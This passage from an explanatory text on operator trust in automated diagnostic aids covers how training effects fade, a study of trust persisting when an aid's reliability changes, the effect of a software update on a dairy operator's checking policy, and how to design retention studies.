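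The studies of washout suggest leaving out refreshers that only lower an operator's general trust. If the original course did no more than that, the refresher's effect will probably wash out just as fast. In the model with a at 0.05, half of any difference disappears after about 14 interactions, so a trainer would have to repeat the session several times a day to maintain the effect.

Rare failures are a better subject for reminders than normal operation, which the dairy operator sees on every shift. She needs a reminder about the sticking flow meter, which causes a wrong diagnosis once a year. In a ten-minute session, the trainer could simulate the fault, have her find the reading that contradicts the aid, and remind her how rare the fault is. It is unclear whether this would keep her checking for another year. If reminders appear too often, operators could also start dismissing them without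 reading them.

### When the system changes

A lasting effect stops being a good thing if the system changes and the operator's trust doesn't. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, tested whether feedback helps people keep up with such changes. They used the earlier task with blue and orange images and again made the aid gradually more reliable for one group and less reliable for the other. This time, the 80 participants learned the right answer after every trial.

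The researchers had expected trust to follow reliability, but it didn't change significantly in either group. People who had started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout the experiment (p < .001), even after it had become no better than chance. The simple model fits these results badly. With a = 0.05, it predicts that each block of 50 trials would remove more than 90 per cent of any earlier difference in trust, and that the other group would trust the aid more well before the end.

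It isn't clear why trust faded in some experiments but persisted in this one. Perhaps a gradual decline is harder to notice than a sudden failure, or participants who had to rate the same statement 30 times started repeating their first answer. But accuracy depended more strongly on the aid's reliability in the group that started with a reliable aid. This suggests that repeated answers don't fully explain the persistence and that this group kept relying on the aid more, which Holland and Neyedli interpret as complacency.

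An update can make an operator's trust in a system inaccurate even when it improves the system. In the earlier example, the dairy operator's best policy was to check every sensor diagnosis and no pump diagnoses, because the aid was wrong about sensors half the time and about pumps only 2 per cent of the time. Suppose a course teaches her this policy, and the manufacturer then releases an update that cuts the aid's error rate for sensors to 2 per cent but raises it for pumps to 10 per cent. The table shows the minutes she would lose to checks and uncaught errors over 100 diagnoses of each kind, at one minute per check and 30 per uncaught error, as before.

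| | Right diagnoses (of 200) | Checks sensors only | Checks pumps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 148 | 160 minutes | 1,600 minutes |
| After the update | 188 | 400 minutes | 160 minutes |

The aid now makes far fewer errors, but the operator who follows her training exactly loses more than twice as much time as before. She would still get full marks on a retention test that used the old aid.

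An operator who never checks pump diagnoses will learn about new errors after an update only when pumps fail, so trainers can't count on experience to correct her trust quickly. The manufacturer should tell customers which kinds of error have become more or less common, and the supervisor should treat a major update as a reason to retrain. A statement that the new version is "more accurate" would be true, but it would probably make the operator even less inclined to check the pumps.

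### What an adequate retention study would need

An untrained group is essential, because untrained operators also learn on the job. In the Berlin missed-fault experiment, they had almost caught up with the exposed group by the second missed fault. Researchers can measure retention as the share of the original difference that remains:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{trained, later}} - d'_{\text{untrained, later}}}{d'_{\text{trained, at first}} - d'_{\text{untrained, at first}}}$$

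Suppose trained operators have a d′ of 1.8 straight after the course and 1.5 three months later, while untrained operators improve from 0.9 to 1.3 over the same period. The trained operators have kept most of their skill, but their advantage has fallen from 0.9 to 0.2, or 22 per cent of its original size. The course no longer makes much difference because the untrained operators have learned nearly as much from experience. It might still have been worthwhile if it prevented a serious error in the first month.

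To separate forgetting from washout, researchers should split both the trained and the untrained operators into three groups, making six in all. One group of each kind should be tested straight after training, one after spending the three months using the automation, and one after spending them on other work. Each operator should take only one test, since a test that includes automation failures is itself a form of failure exposure. For the groups that keep using the automation, researchers should record how often each operator used it and what failures they met, because operators who met different numbers of failures have in effect received different treatments.

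The test should mix right and wrong advice so that researchers can calculate P(follow | right) and P(follow | wrong). It should also include a type of failure that the course did not cover. For example, if operators practised with wrong diagnoses, the aid should also miss a fault. The software should stay the same until the test is over. Researchers could then tell everyone about an update, change where the aid makes its errors, and see whether trained operators adjust faster or keep applying what they learned.

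If 40 per cent of untrained operators and 20 per cent of trained ones followed a single wrong diagnosis, such a study would need about 80 people in each group, or nearly 500 in all, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Staging more failures per person would give more data, but operators would learn from the first failure and behave differently at the second. Measuring which gauges people open, as the Berlin researchers did, needs fewer participants.

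An employer with fewer operators could leave the groups that do other work out of the study. If a railway trains half its signalling centres this year and half the next, as suggested earlier, researchers can test some signallers from both halves just after the first course and different signallers from both halves just before the second. They would learn how much of the benefit remains after a year of normal use, but not whether the rest was lost through forgetting or through using the automation.
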